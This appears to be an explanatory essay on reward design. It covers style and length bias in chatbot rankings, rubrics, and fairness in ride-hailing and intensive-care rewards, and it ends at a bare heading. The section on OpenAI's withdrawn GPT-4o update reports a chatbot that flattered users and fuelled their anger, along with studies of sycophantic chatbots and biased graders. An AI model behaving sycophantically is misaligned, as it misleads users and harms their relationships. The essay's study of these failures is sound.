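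They propose that a system should follow the standards of its role. A good assistant, they suggest, admits when it doesn't know what someone wants, leaves hard choices to the person who has to live with them, and refuses to harm others. People's picks would still be useful as data for learning those standards. They point out that much chatbot training already works this way, even if its developers describe it differently. The judges usually report which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they would like for themselves. A judge who never cooks can still say which of two recipes is more helpful.

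They accept reward learning for tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or helping with maths homework, where people readily trade price against quality or time against comfort, and a single learned score can express the trade well enough. They object to using such a score for a system that acts across the whole of someone's life.

This is a convincing description of what judges do, but it is less complete as a solution because roles have disputed standards too. A physiotherapist would tell the man with the new hip to slow down, while a friend might help him run for the bus. Someone has to decide which one a leg support should resemble. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to settle such questions collectively, and they present their paper as a research agenda, not a decisive argument.

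### Compared with a designer's guess

Anyone who gives up on learning from people still needs a reward function, which an engineer usually designs by trial and error. This is still learning from human judgement, but from a single person who keeps no record of the comparisons. The Hungry Thirsty study showed that this approach can fail badly.

Christiano and colleagues offer some evidence that comparisons do better. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons from people trained the robots nearly as well as the official reward function did. With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons, the robots did slightly better than with the official function, perhaps because the learned scores provided more useful feedback along the way. Results on video games were more mixed, and with human judges the program never got past the first level of Qbert. Judging 5,000 comparisons cost only about 36 dollars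 at the American minimum wage.

Those tasks had official rewards to measure success against, so the results show that comparisons can convey a standard, but not that the standard is good. Comparisons are still very useful, because they largely solve the problem of a designer who can recognise good walking but can't write a formula for it. They also leave a record of disagreement that other people can inspect, such as a 55 to 45 split, whereas an engineer's choice of 1.9 as a weight doesn't reveal who would have preferred 2.1.

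How much to trust the result depends on what the judges can know. Someone who wants an elegant backflip can judge one by looking. The wearer of a leg support can feel which setting is comfortable, and an engineer can't, so the wearer's choices should be a better guide to comfort than the engineer's guess. Those choices are much weaker evidence of how his knee will be in ten years, because he can't feel that yet.

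## Should length, style and agreeableness count in a language model's answers?

A chatbot asked whether rice left out overnight is safe to reheat could reply in one sentence, or in six paragraphs with headings and a bulleted list. It could begin by praising the question, or say flatly that the rice should be thrown away. All of these replies answer the question, so whoever trains the chatbot needs some way to rank them. Length, formatting and tone can count for the same reasons as a walking robot's speed or posture. They may help with something else, be part of the task, affect other people or be a matter of taste.

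Roboticists set their reward weights by hand, but a chatbot's reward model usually learns how to score answers from people's choices between them. Nobody then decides how much a heading adds to an answer's score, and researchers have to find out afterwards.

### What human and automated judges prefer

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat app that occasionally shows users two answers to the same message, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model. Users can choose one answer or call both good or both bad, and the app hides the models' names until they have voted. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 English words) longer than its rival won 67 per cent of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent.

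Users also preferred answers with more formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users took the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but adds that an unmeasured factor might explain the pattern. The users weren't typical of the public. Nearly nine in ten had a college degree, and their median age was 31.

Tone matters too. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model sort the site's answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and mildly negative ones 78 per cent. Cheerfulness may not explain all of this, because the models that write cheerful answers may also write longer or better ones. When the researchers estimated the effects of tone, formatting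 and length together, length had by far the largest effect. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to make fun of them.

Developers often replace human judges with language models, which are faster and cheaper but judge answers differently. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with answers altered to exaggerate one feature at a time. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while language-model judges chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Reward models differed most from people on vague answers and jargon, and least on structure. A developer who trains a chatbot with automated judges could end up with more flattery than people prefer.

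Automated judges also give higher scores to longer answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this for every quality the judges rated. That doesn't prove the judges were wrong, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs.

Researchers need some idea of how good an answer is before they can call a preference for it a bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines length bias as favouring longer answers that are no better at the task, or are worse. This is sensible, but it requires a way to judge the task separately from length. The paper also lists "concreteness", a preference for specific details such as numbers and technical terms. A judge who rewards irrelevant statistics is making a mistake, but a specific number is useful when someone asks how long to boil an egg.

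*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises research which found that training can greatly amplify even a slight preference for length in the data. Engineers have tried balancing the data so that longer answers don't win more often, and training the reward model to score length separately from everything else. Both methods weakened the link between length and reward, but the reward models then predicted people's choices less accurately. On questions where people preferred the longer answer, the models were wrong more than twice as often as before.

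A correction that stops a chatbot from earning points by writing more may also lead it to earn them in another way. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies flattery and a confident tone as the most likely replacements.

### Taking style out of the rankings

Public rankings have the same problem. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) based its ranking of text models on 9.2 million votes and 427 models. The leader had 1,527 points and the tenth-placed model had 1,501, so a modest correction can change the order.

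LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced such a correction, called style control, when the site was still Chatbot Arena. The ordinary ranking uses the comparison formula from the previous section, with a score for each model instead of each clip. Style control adds a term for each feature of style. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = S(score of A − score of B + k × length gap).

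S is the same S-shaped curve, and k measures how much length sways the voters. The length gap is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens have a gap of 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens have a gap of 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the gaps to compare length with other features.

The calculation can separate length from the models' scores because answers from the same model vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, the calculation attributes the difference to length instead of raising the model's score. The final ranking uses only the scores.

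LMSYS estimated k at 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. Suppose model A beats model B in 60 per cent of votes, and A's answers are always one unit longer on the rescaled measure. Style control then estimates that A would win 54 per cent of votes if the answers were equally long. If A's answers were two units longer, the estimate would be 48 per cent, so B would rank above A.

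Scale AI applied a similar correction in September 2025. In the uncorrected ranking, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat second. After the correction for length, formatting and loading time, GPT-5 Chat came first and Gemini fourth. Length was the main reason Gemini fell, since correcting for length alone also put it fourth, while correcting for formatting alone left it first.

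Both rankings use the same votes. The first shows which models' answers people chose, while the second estimates which they would have chosen if the answers had matched in length, formatting and loading time. Anyone who calls the second ranking the true one is assuming that these features shouldn't count. That is reasonable for a company that wants a model to extract figures from invoices. But someone who wants help with a confusing letter from the tax office has to read the answer as the model wrote it, and may find a longer explanation helpful.

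Even people who think length shouldn't count in itself could worry that the correction removes too much. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If it does, the calculation would attribute some of the improvement to length. LMSYS hadn't run an experiment that deliberately varied length, and it acknowledged that what counts as a distorting factor is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

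Other corrections hardly need defending. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site found voters in a new kind of comparison favouring whichever answer was on the left, and added a term to remove the effect. Nobody thinks an answer is better for being on the left. The same mathematics can remove the effect of position, length or warmth, so it can't show which of them should be removed.

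In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects on searches than on ordinary chat, and made the ranking without style control the default for search while it studied why. Arena publishes rankings both with and without style control in four categories, including text and search.

Developers can also tailor a model to the voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The Decoder reported that it fell from second place to fifth when the ranking controlled for style. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the site saying that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The complaint was about disclosure, since the site could hardly object to a model for pleasing voters when its ranking measures what voters prefer.

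### When style is part of the answer

Clarity and warmth can be part of what makes an answer good. Someone changing a tyre can find her place more easily in a numbered list than in a solid block of text with the same facts. A man who has just learned that he has cancer and asks what happens next needs warmth as well as accurate information. In both cases, style control would treat part of what helped the person as a distortion.

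Arena made a similar point in July 2026, writing that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do". It worried more that good style might hide mistakes, so it began to look for the mistakes directly.

1. A program takes a sample of the site's comparisons and extracts the claims that someone could check on the web.
2. Search programs estimate the probability that each claim is true.
3. The answer whose claims have the higher average probability wins the comparison, and a larger gap makes for a stronger win.
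4. A combined ranking gives these results a weight of 25 per cent and the human votes the remaining 75.

Arena checked about 1.3 million claims from its text comparisons in this way and judged 87 per cent of them true. A model's popularity with voters was only weakly related to its accuracy. A long answer full of facts can win votes and still contain more mistakes, while an answer that makes no definite claims avoids mistakes but doesn't please voters.

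This seems a better response to the worry about mistakes than removing style, because a wrong date is wrong in any format. But the 25 per cent weight on accuracy is still a choice, and it affects which models do well. As it rises, OpenAI's models tend to gain or stay level, while Anthropic's and Google's tend to lose or stay level. Checking facts also can't determine how long the answer about the rice should be when all six paragraphs are true.

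### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, an update that changed how OpenAI weighted its rewards made ChatGPT flatter users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a term that covers both flattery and agreeing with people regardless of the truth.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals. In choosing them, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its published rules, and whether users like them. The update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which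 had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's account doesn't give the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a man tells the chatbot that he will put all his savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 4 from the thumbs, while a gushing answer gets 6 and 9. If the thumbs have a weight of 10 per cent, the candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. At 40 per cent, the gushing answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, although the scores from each signal haven't changed. The order changes when the weight on the thumbs passes about 29 per cent.

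The updated model complimented users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

Before launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI says this was because some of them were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks didn't include a test for it. It gave the users' good ratings more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

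The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see a problem and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and let behaviour problems block a release even when the ratings look good.

### What a better test would have caught

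Much of this was a measurement error. OpenAI treated approval as a sign that an answer had served the user, and it didn't test for cases where users approved of answers that didn't serve them. It already knew that it didn't want sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, had an entire section against it. A good test would have shown that the updated model broke this rule, and OpenAI wouldn't have needed philosophy to interpret the result.

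Testing can't as easily settle whether a company should overrule its users. OpenAI now says it was wrong to launch the update and that, although it builds its models for its users, it is responsible for interpreting their feedback correctly. That seems right, but it means OpenAI will sometimes withhold an answer that users like because another would be better for them, which requires a view of what it owes them.

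OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, attributes the update's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This would often help, since the man who lost his savings in the restaurant would probably think less of the gushing answer a year later. But suppose a woman's chatbot always takes her side against her brother, and she is happy with it for ten years. Even a perfect forecast of her satisfaction would favour the flattery. Someone who thinks the chatbot is failing her must appeal to something other than her satisfaction, such as her interest in knowing the truth. Her brother also has an interest in what the chatbot tells her, but he doesn't get to rate its answers.

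Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later studied quarrels like this one in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They ran two studies with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

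The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised, and some of those who stood their ground may have been right. But the result suggests that collecting more ratings won't solve the problem, because the participants preferred the chatbot that made them less willing to make peace.

OpenAI also wants to offer users a choice of personalities, since no single default can suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week. This works well for matters of taste, because people who dislike exclamation marks can turn them off without affecting anyone else. It is less clear that the woman with the brother should be able to choose a chatbot that always agrees with her. If OpenAI did allow it, most people would probably keep the default it chose.

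### Writing the standard down

A developer can write down what a good answer is instead of relying on ratings to define it. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in what it calls a constitution for its language model, Claude. Both companies discuss what a model should do when the truth is unwelcome.

In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them. A model may show that it understands why a user holds an opinion, but it shouldn't change its own position just to agree. When people ask for criticism of their work, OpenAI wants the model to be a firm sounding board instead of handing out praise.

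Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is more explicit about lies told out of kindness. It says that Claude shouldn't tell even the white lies that many people think are acceptable, such as telling someone that you love a disappointing present. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and how to put it compassionately. Anthropic describes this standard as being "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic".

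The two companies agree on most cases. Suppose a widower asks whether his wife would have lived if he had called the ambulance an hour earlier, and the truthful answer is "possibly". A model that followed either document wouldn't tell him that calling earlier would have made no difference. It could truthfully emphasize how little he could have known at the time. But neither principle determines how soon the model should say "possibly", or whether it should first ask if he really wants to know. A doctor and a close friend might handle this differently and both be honest.

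A principle affects training only when it changes a reward or an example that the model learns from. Anthropic has said that Claude itself uses the constitution to produce training material, including rankings of possible answers. Another method is to turn the principle into a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

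Suppose a woman sends a chatbot the first chapter of her novel and mentions that she is about to leave her job to write full time. The chapter has good dialogue, but nothing happens for twenty pages. The chatbot could reply only that the chapter is dull and that no agent will read past the second page. More gently, it could praise the dialogue, wish her well and add that the opening "takes its time". A developer might turn the principle of candour into the four criteria below.

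| Criterion | Points | Blunt answer | Gentle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the most serious weakness | 5 | Met | Depends on the grader |
| Says nothing false about the quality | 4 | Met | Met |
| Points out a real strength | 2 | Not met | Met |
| Is considerate | 1 | Not met | Met |

The blunt answer gets 9 of 12 points, a reward of 0.75. The gentle answer gets all 12 points, a reward of 1, if the grader counts "takes its time" as identifying the weakness, but only 7 points, a reward of 0.58, if the grader counts it as hiding the weakness. The developer has written down every criterion and weight, but which answer training makes more common still depends on how the grader interprets those three words.

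Developers can combine rubrics with people's votes. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million votes together with explicit rubrics, and one of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place in Arena's own ranking. That ranking depends on the votes of Arena's users, so the result is good evidence that the combination pleases them, but weaker evidence that the images are better in other ways.

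The great advantage of a written standard is that other people can read it and object. Because OpenAI had published its rules, Adler could say that the GPT-4o update broke them, but nobody outside the company could have pointed to the weight on the thumbs-up signal. A writing teacher could likewise object to the rubric in the table, arguing that consideration deserves 3 points instead of 1 because a beginner who feels humiliated won't take in the criticism. With that change, the blunt answer would get 9 points out of 14 and the gentle answer would get at least 9, even from the stricter grader.

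But publishing a rule doesn't make the model follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already had its section against sycophancy when the company launched the update, and OpenAI concluded that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests. When choosing reward signals, it also considered other things besides agreement with the Model Spec, such as whether users liked the answers, and a signal with a larger weight can override even a clear principle.

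Language models used as graders also have biases. They chose flattering answers far more often than people did, so a grader asked whether an answer "is considerate" may give the point for flattery. Arena reported in September 2026 that these graders also pick their own answers 70 per cent more often than people pick them, which is a concern for a company that uses a model to grade its successors. Narrow criteria, unlike "is considerate", should leave less room for these biases than a request for an overall score.

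The developer can compare the grader's decisions with people's and correct the grader where they differ. For the novel, the developer would ask some readers whether "takes its time" tells the writer what is wrong with her chapter. An editor used to writing polite rejections might hear the criticism at once, while the writer, who is about to leave her job, might take it as a compliment. The developer could add a note telling the grader to judge the phrase as the writer would understand it. This would settle the case, but only because the developer had decided that being honest with someone means making sure she understands.

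## How the answer depends on values, and who may decide

If a developer decides that a chatbot must make sure a novelist understands its criticism, nobody else loses anything. But many reward functions affect who gets something scarce, such as well-paid journeys for drivers or appointments for patients. People with different views of fairness will want different functions, and whoever chooses between them also decides who goes without.

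### Four rewards for a ride-hailing app

*Designing Reward Functions*, Harvard's slides for a reinforcement learning course, has students design a program that matches drivers with customers and sets prices. The program can observe demand, traffic, the drivers' locations and the current price. The slides offer four possible rewards, and students must identify whose interests each one favours. The slides don't give the answers, but some are easy to work out.

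| Reward | Who gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid to the company | Its owners | Fares rise most for people who have no other way to travel |
| Money paid to the driver per hour | Drivers | The app turns down short, cheap trips |
| Rides per hour | People making short trips in the centre | Someone who needs a long ride to a hospital keeps waiting |
| Less distance travelled per day | Residents, who get quieter streets | The best score goes to an app that never sends a car |

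The last reward has the same fault as the driving rewards that ranked a parked car wrongly, and an engineer would soon notice it. A company could run an app based on any of the other three, and might defend it.

The slides also give an example that weights three aims equally: money for the company, money for the drivers and the number of rides per hour. If every dollar of a fare goes to either the company or its drivers, the score is the same whether the company keeps 10 per cent or 60 per cent. So although the function sounds like a compromise between them, it leaves out how the fare is split, which is what they are most likely to argue about.

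The score also treats one ride as worth one dollar, because it adds fare revenue in dollars to the number of rides. Suppose 1,000 people an hour pay $20 each, for a score of 20,000 + 1,000 = 21,000. If the fare rises to $22 and 50 people walk instead, the score is 20,900 + 950 = 21,850, so the program learns to raise the fare.

### Three drivers and three principles

Harvard's slides then list, without arguing for any of them, three principles that ethicists have proposed: improving the lives of the least well-off, maximising the total benefit to society, and aiming for equal gains. A small example shows that these principles can require different rewards. Three drivers earn 100, 60 and 20 a day, and the company can choose between three rules for sharing out the journeys.

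| | Now | Rule X | Rule Y | Rule Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 100 | 150 | 105 | 112 |
| Second driver | 60 | 70 | 65 | 72 |
| Third driver | 20 | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| Total gain | | 60 | 30 | 36 |
| Lowest income | 20 | 20 | 40 | 32 |
| Smallest gain | | 0 | 5 | 12 |

An engineer could write each principle as a reward in one line of code. The program picks X if the reward is the sum of the three incomes, Y if it is the lowest income, and Z if it is the smallest gain. A reward for equality alone would not work for Z, because a rule that took 12 from every driver would also get the maximum reward. Even with a perfect forecast of every income, the engineer might not know which reward to use.

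The reason for maximising the total is that a gain counts the same whoever receives it. The main objection is that the third driver gets nothing under X, and the 150 that the first driver now earns does not compensate him.

Someone who defends maximising total income has two good replies. One is that the company could use X and share the extra 60 equally. The drivers would earn 120, 80 and 40, which is better than Z for all of them, and better than Y for two and no worse for the third. This is a strong argument for X if the company will share the money, but a reward for total income is the same whether or not it does.

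The other reply is that the principle is about benefit, not money. An extra 20 probably does more good for someone on 20 than for someone on 100. Suppose every doubling of a driver's income brings one unit of benefit. Then X adds 0.81 units in total, Y adds 1.19 and Z adds 1.10, so the principle that seemed to favour X now favours Y. The designer has to decide how much people benefit from extra money before adding up the gains.

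The case for helping the worst-off is that they have the strongest claim to an improvement. Donohue, in *CS 184*, describes a 2022 version of the Harvard class that drew on the American political philosopher John Rawls. Under his "difference principle", inequalities are just only if they benefit the least well-off members of society as much as possible. The usual objection is that this gives the worst-off too much priority. Someone following the principle would choose a rule that added 21 to the lowest income and nothing to the others over one that added 20 to the lowest and 100 to each of the others. Rawls also meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, so a designer who borrows it for an app has to explain why it applies there.

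Donohue distinguishes the people a system makes worst off from those who are worst off in society generally. The third driver may earn 20 because he drives for an hour a day to get out of the house. The person with the strongest claim might not be a driver. Donohue's students read news reports about a judge's ruling that Uber didn't have to provide wheelchair-accessible cars in every city, and about pricing algorithms that charged more in non-white areas. A reward based on the lowest-earning driver's income has no term for a wheelchair user who can't get a ride.

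Equal gains have a different appeal. When a company changes the rules for people who already work for it, a driver can fairly ask why someone else should gain more, and under Z nobody has that complaint. But Z leaves the existing gap of 80 between the highest and lowest incomes in place. Requiring strictly equal gains would also exclude a rule that added 12, 12 and 30, although that rule is at least as good as Z for every driver.

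### What a hospital's reward can miss

In hospitals, designers also have to find something to measure. Zhao (2026) reviews the field in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* and finds that hospitals seldom have a single, timely reward signal that everyone accepts.

Survival gives a program very little to learn from, although it seems the obvious choice of reward. Deaths are the less common outcome even among severely ill patients. About a quarter of the patients died in a database of severe COVID-19 cases from 25 Dutch intensive care units. The reward also comes late, as it does in the maze with a reward only at the exit. A program that makes a decision every hour for two weeks makes 336 decisions before it learns whether the patient lived.

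Designers therefore add measurements that arrive sooner or are easier to collect. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used the Dutch data to train programs that recommend ventilator settings. They rewarded signs that the lungs were working better, along with survival and other final outcomes. They wanted to improve patients' quality of life but had too little information about patients after they left hospital, so they used the length of the stay in intensive care as a stand-in.

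A short hospital stay often means a quick recovery, but it can also mean that the hospital sent someone home too soon. Suppose a reward function subtracts 1 point for each day in hospital and 100 points for a death there. Sending frail patients home a day early saves a point each, and if some of them die at home, the hospital also avoids the 100-point penalty, so both terms favour the worse decision. Counting deaths for a month after discharge would largely fix this, and that improvement would be purely technical.

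Rewarding a program for the number of patients treated raises a question of fairness. Suppose a clinic has two free hours, and an appointment takes 20 minutes, or 30 if the patient needs an interpreter. The clinic can see six patients who don't need interpreters or four who do. A program with this reward will put patients who need interpreters at the back of the queue every day. Zhao adds that such a choice can reinforce itself, because people who get less care show less benefit in the records, which can then seem to justify giving them less care.

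Zhao points out that equal treatment, equal opportunity, equal benefit and equal health can each require a different policy when there isn't enough care for everyone. Giving each group the same number of appointments would be equal in one sense, but patients who need interpreters may have waited longer and be sicker when they arrive. The clinic can't use a measure of fairness to decide which kind of equality to aim for.

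Records can also mislead a program about whether a treatment works, because doctors treat sicker patients differently and sicker patients do worse anyway. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) examines this problem in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, using 14 versions of the reward. The researchers measured disability on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One version of the reward compares a patient's score after three months with the score a separate model predicted from her condition before treatment.

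Suppose lower scores are better, and a patient predicted to score 4 scores 3, while another predicted to score 1 scores 2. If only the final score counts, the second patient earns the higher reward. Compared with the predictions, the first did better than expected and the second did worse. The researchers use this version to test for misleading results, not to measure how much the treatment helped.

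This correction addresses a problem of evidence, but the scale still contains a value judgement. The reward divides the score by 6, so every step counts the same. Going from severe disability to death changes the reward by the same amount as going from no symptoms to minor ones. Some people would think that absurd, while others would rather die than live with the worst disability on the scale.

### A reward for pain and a reward for survival

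Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, show how much the recommended treatment can depend on the reward. They used records of 47,144 intensive care stays by 30,087 adults to train programs that suggest hourly doses of opioids (strong painkillers), the sedative propofol and two other types of drug. No patient received treatment based on the programs' suggestions.

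Leaving discounting aside, the total reward for one stay was

−(average pain) − w × (1 if the patient died, 0 if not),

where average pain runs from 0 to 1, and deaths count until 30 days after discharge. One program learned with w = 0, so that only pain mattered. The other learned with w = 10.

Both programs also had to stay close to what doctors had done, and on average they did, but they differed on patients who had several other illnesses. For these patients, the program that learned only from pain recommended more opioids and less propofol, while the program that also learned from deaths did the opposite. For one patient with many illnesses, the second program's lower opioid doses were consistent with clinical guidelines for fragile patients.

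Romero-Hernández and Camara then measured how closely the doctors' doses had matched each program's suggestions in the 20% of stays kept out of training. A closer match with either program correlated with less pain. But a closer match with the pain-only program also correlated with slightly more deaths (0.119, on a scale from −1 to 1), while a closer match with the other program correlated with fewer (−0.316).

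These figures don't show that either program would save lives or cause deaths. Doctors may give more opioids to people who are already dying, to keep them comfortable. An opioid-heavy program's advice would then match the care of patients who died, even if the drugs had harmed nobody. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their results preliminary and say they capture associations, not causes. There is much stronger evidence that changing one weight reversed the advice for the sickest patients.

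A patient could understand what the weight w means. If average pain falls from 6 to 4 on a ten-point scale, the reward rises by 0.2. With w = 10, a 2 percentage point increase in the risk of death cancels that gain exactly.

The programs used a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, which made later penalties count for less. In a five-day stay, the penalty for death comes at the end, so it shrinks from 10 points to about 3, as seen from the first hour. The penalty for pain is spread over the whole stay and therefore keeps about 58 per cent of its weight. With discounting, the same relief is worth a larger rise in the risk of death, nearly 4 percentage points.

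Romero-Hernández and Camara seem to have chosen the weight of 10, along with their neural networks' settings, by looking for small prediction errors. That is a sensible way to choose a learning rate, but a small error doesn't show how much pain a person should bear for a better chance of living. A woman who expects to recover and see her children grow up might want a weight much larger than 10. A man with a few weeks to live might want the program that learned only from pain, even if it did shorten his life.

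### Keeping exclusions out of the trade-off

A hospital doesn't always have to agree on one weighting. Roggeveen and colleagues didn't know how much short-term signs should count against final outcomes, so they trained policies with six weightings, from 0.25 to 8, and tested each policy on all six. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well at first, but 44 per cent of those did poorly when the weighting changed.

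That leaves more than 9,000 policies that also did well under the other weightings. Doctors who disagree about the weights might all accept the same one. But the test can't detect a problem that all six weightings share, such as using a short stay as a proxy for a good life afterwards.

Zhao recommends that researchers treat this kind of check as a main result. If a small change in the reward leads to a very different policy, they have found a problem with the reward rather than the best treatment. Where people disagree about the trade-off, Zhao would rather show them the range of possible compromises than a single weighted score.

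Some options should be ruled out entirely. Zhao advises against representing firm clinical exclusions only as large penalties, because a program can accept a penalty in exchange for a larger gain, as the delivery robot did when a closed lift made the risky corridor much faster. If a patient is allergic to a drug, the program shouldn't be able to choose it, however high it scores.

Roggeveen and colleagues built a restriction of this kind into their ventilator policies. From one decision to the next, a policy could change the air pressure and the oxygen level by at most one step each, however large the predicted benefit of a bigger change.

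This seems right for sudden jumps and allergies, where almost nobody would want an exception. It is harder to justify where exceptions matter. A rule against high opioid doses for frail patients would prevent some deaths but leave other patients in severe pain for their last days. Zhao wants hospitals to record which safety rules they treat as inviolable, who chose the objective and whose outcomes count.

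### Why Gabriel calls the problem political

The weight on survival could come from the intensive care doctors, the hospital's managers, an insurer, the patients or the engineer writing the code. Gabriel thinks the central question is who has the authority to decide. Borrowing a phrase from Rawls, he calls the problem of aligning AI with values "political not metaphysical".

Gabriel starts from the fact that sensible, well-meaning people hold different beliefs about how to live, which Rawls called reasonable pluralism. He doubts that any existing moral theory is the whole truth. But even someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument. Building it into a powerful system anyway would impose it on people who reject it, and could become a form of domination. Gabriel concludes that designers should look for a fair way to choose principles,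 which they can do before philosophers settle whether there are moral facts.

This is persuasive for systems that many people have to share. The three drivers need a single dispatch rule, but they can settle on one without agreeing on the nature of justice. Gabriel describes three routes to a fair choice and says designers could combine them.

### Shared principles, tried on the hospital

One approach is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. One person may value these rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because the rights reduce suffering.

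A hospital could rule out several kinds of behaviour this way. Almost everyone would agree that a program mustn't experiment on patients without their consent or give someone worse care because of her ethnicity. People would agree less about how to use the clinic's two free hours. Most people believe in some right to health care, but that belief doesn't determine whether six quick appointments are better than four long ones.

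Gabriel acknowledges this limitation. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but give no guidance in many situations. Rights to goods and services give more guidance, but they have less support. He also cites a study of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on principles such as fairness, transparency and privacy but differed over what the principles meant. The clinic's managers could all sign a statement in favour of fairness even if some meant equal waiting times and others meant equal health.

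A hospital might use the standards of its own society, which could reasonably differ from those of another country. Gabriel thinks this works only up to a point, partly because a society can widely accept oppressive practices. An app that runs in 60 countries also can't easily follow each country's idea of justice.

### The veil of ignorance, tried on the drivers

Another approach comes from Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their place in society or their own moral beliefs, so nobody can pick a principle because it suits them.

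Suppose the three drivers have to choose a dispatch rule without knowing which of them they will be. If each has an equal chance of being any of the three, the expected income is 80 under X, 70 under Y and 72 under Z. Someone who wants the highest average chooses X, while someone who mainly fears ending up on 20 chooses Y. Rawls thought people behind the veil of ignorance would be cautious and protect the worst position. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average.

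The veil of ignorance rules out some choices. Nobody behind it would accept a rule that left all three drivers worse off, and nobody could favour the first driver just for being the first driver. But choosing between X and Y still requires a judgement about how cautious people ought to be, which is most of what the drivers disagreed about.

Gabriel thinks people behind the veil of ignorance would probably insist on safety. He suggests more tentatively that they would want human control and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. He also expects them to choose different principles for different uses, so a rule that suits a taxi app may not suit a hospital.

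Rawls's veil of ignorance is closer to real life in intensive care, because most healthy people don't know whether they will ever need it or what condition they would be in. Asking them now how to weigh pain against survival would roughly reproduce his thought experiment, although people often can't imagine being that ill.

### A vote among the drivers

The remaining option is to combine people's actual views. Gabriel describes two ways to do this. A system could continuously collect people's preferences and add them up, or people could settle the principles by discussion and voting. He expects great difficulties with the first, because individual preferences are often inconsistent. The economist Kenneth Arrow and others have also proved that any rule for combining rankings must break at least one of a set of conditions that seem mild and reasonable.

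The three drivers could simply vote. If each wants the highest income for himself, they rank the rules as follows.

| Driver | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Z | Y |
| Second | Z | X | Y |
| Third | Y | Z | X |

If each driver votes for a favourite, the result is a three-way tie. If they vote on two rules at a time, Z beats both X and Y by two votes to one. So Z could reasonably be called the drivers' choice, although it has neither the largest total nor the best result for the lowest earner.

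The outcome also depends on who has a vote. If the company had ten drivers and six were in the first driver's position, X would win every vote, and the lowest earners would get nothing. Giving people an equal vote therefore doesn't guarantee that the result will treat them well. If passengers could vote too, they might prefer a rule that isn't in the table.

Gabriel still thinks a vote can give a decision legitimacy that the other routes can't, because people have actually endorsed it rather than merely being told that they would have. This matters more for a system that operates across a whole country than for one that suggests songs.

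### A public vote on a chatbot's rules

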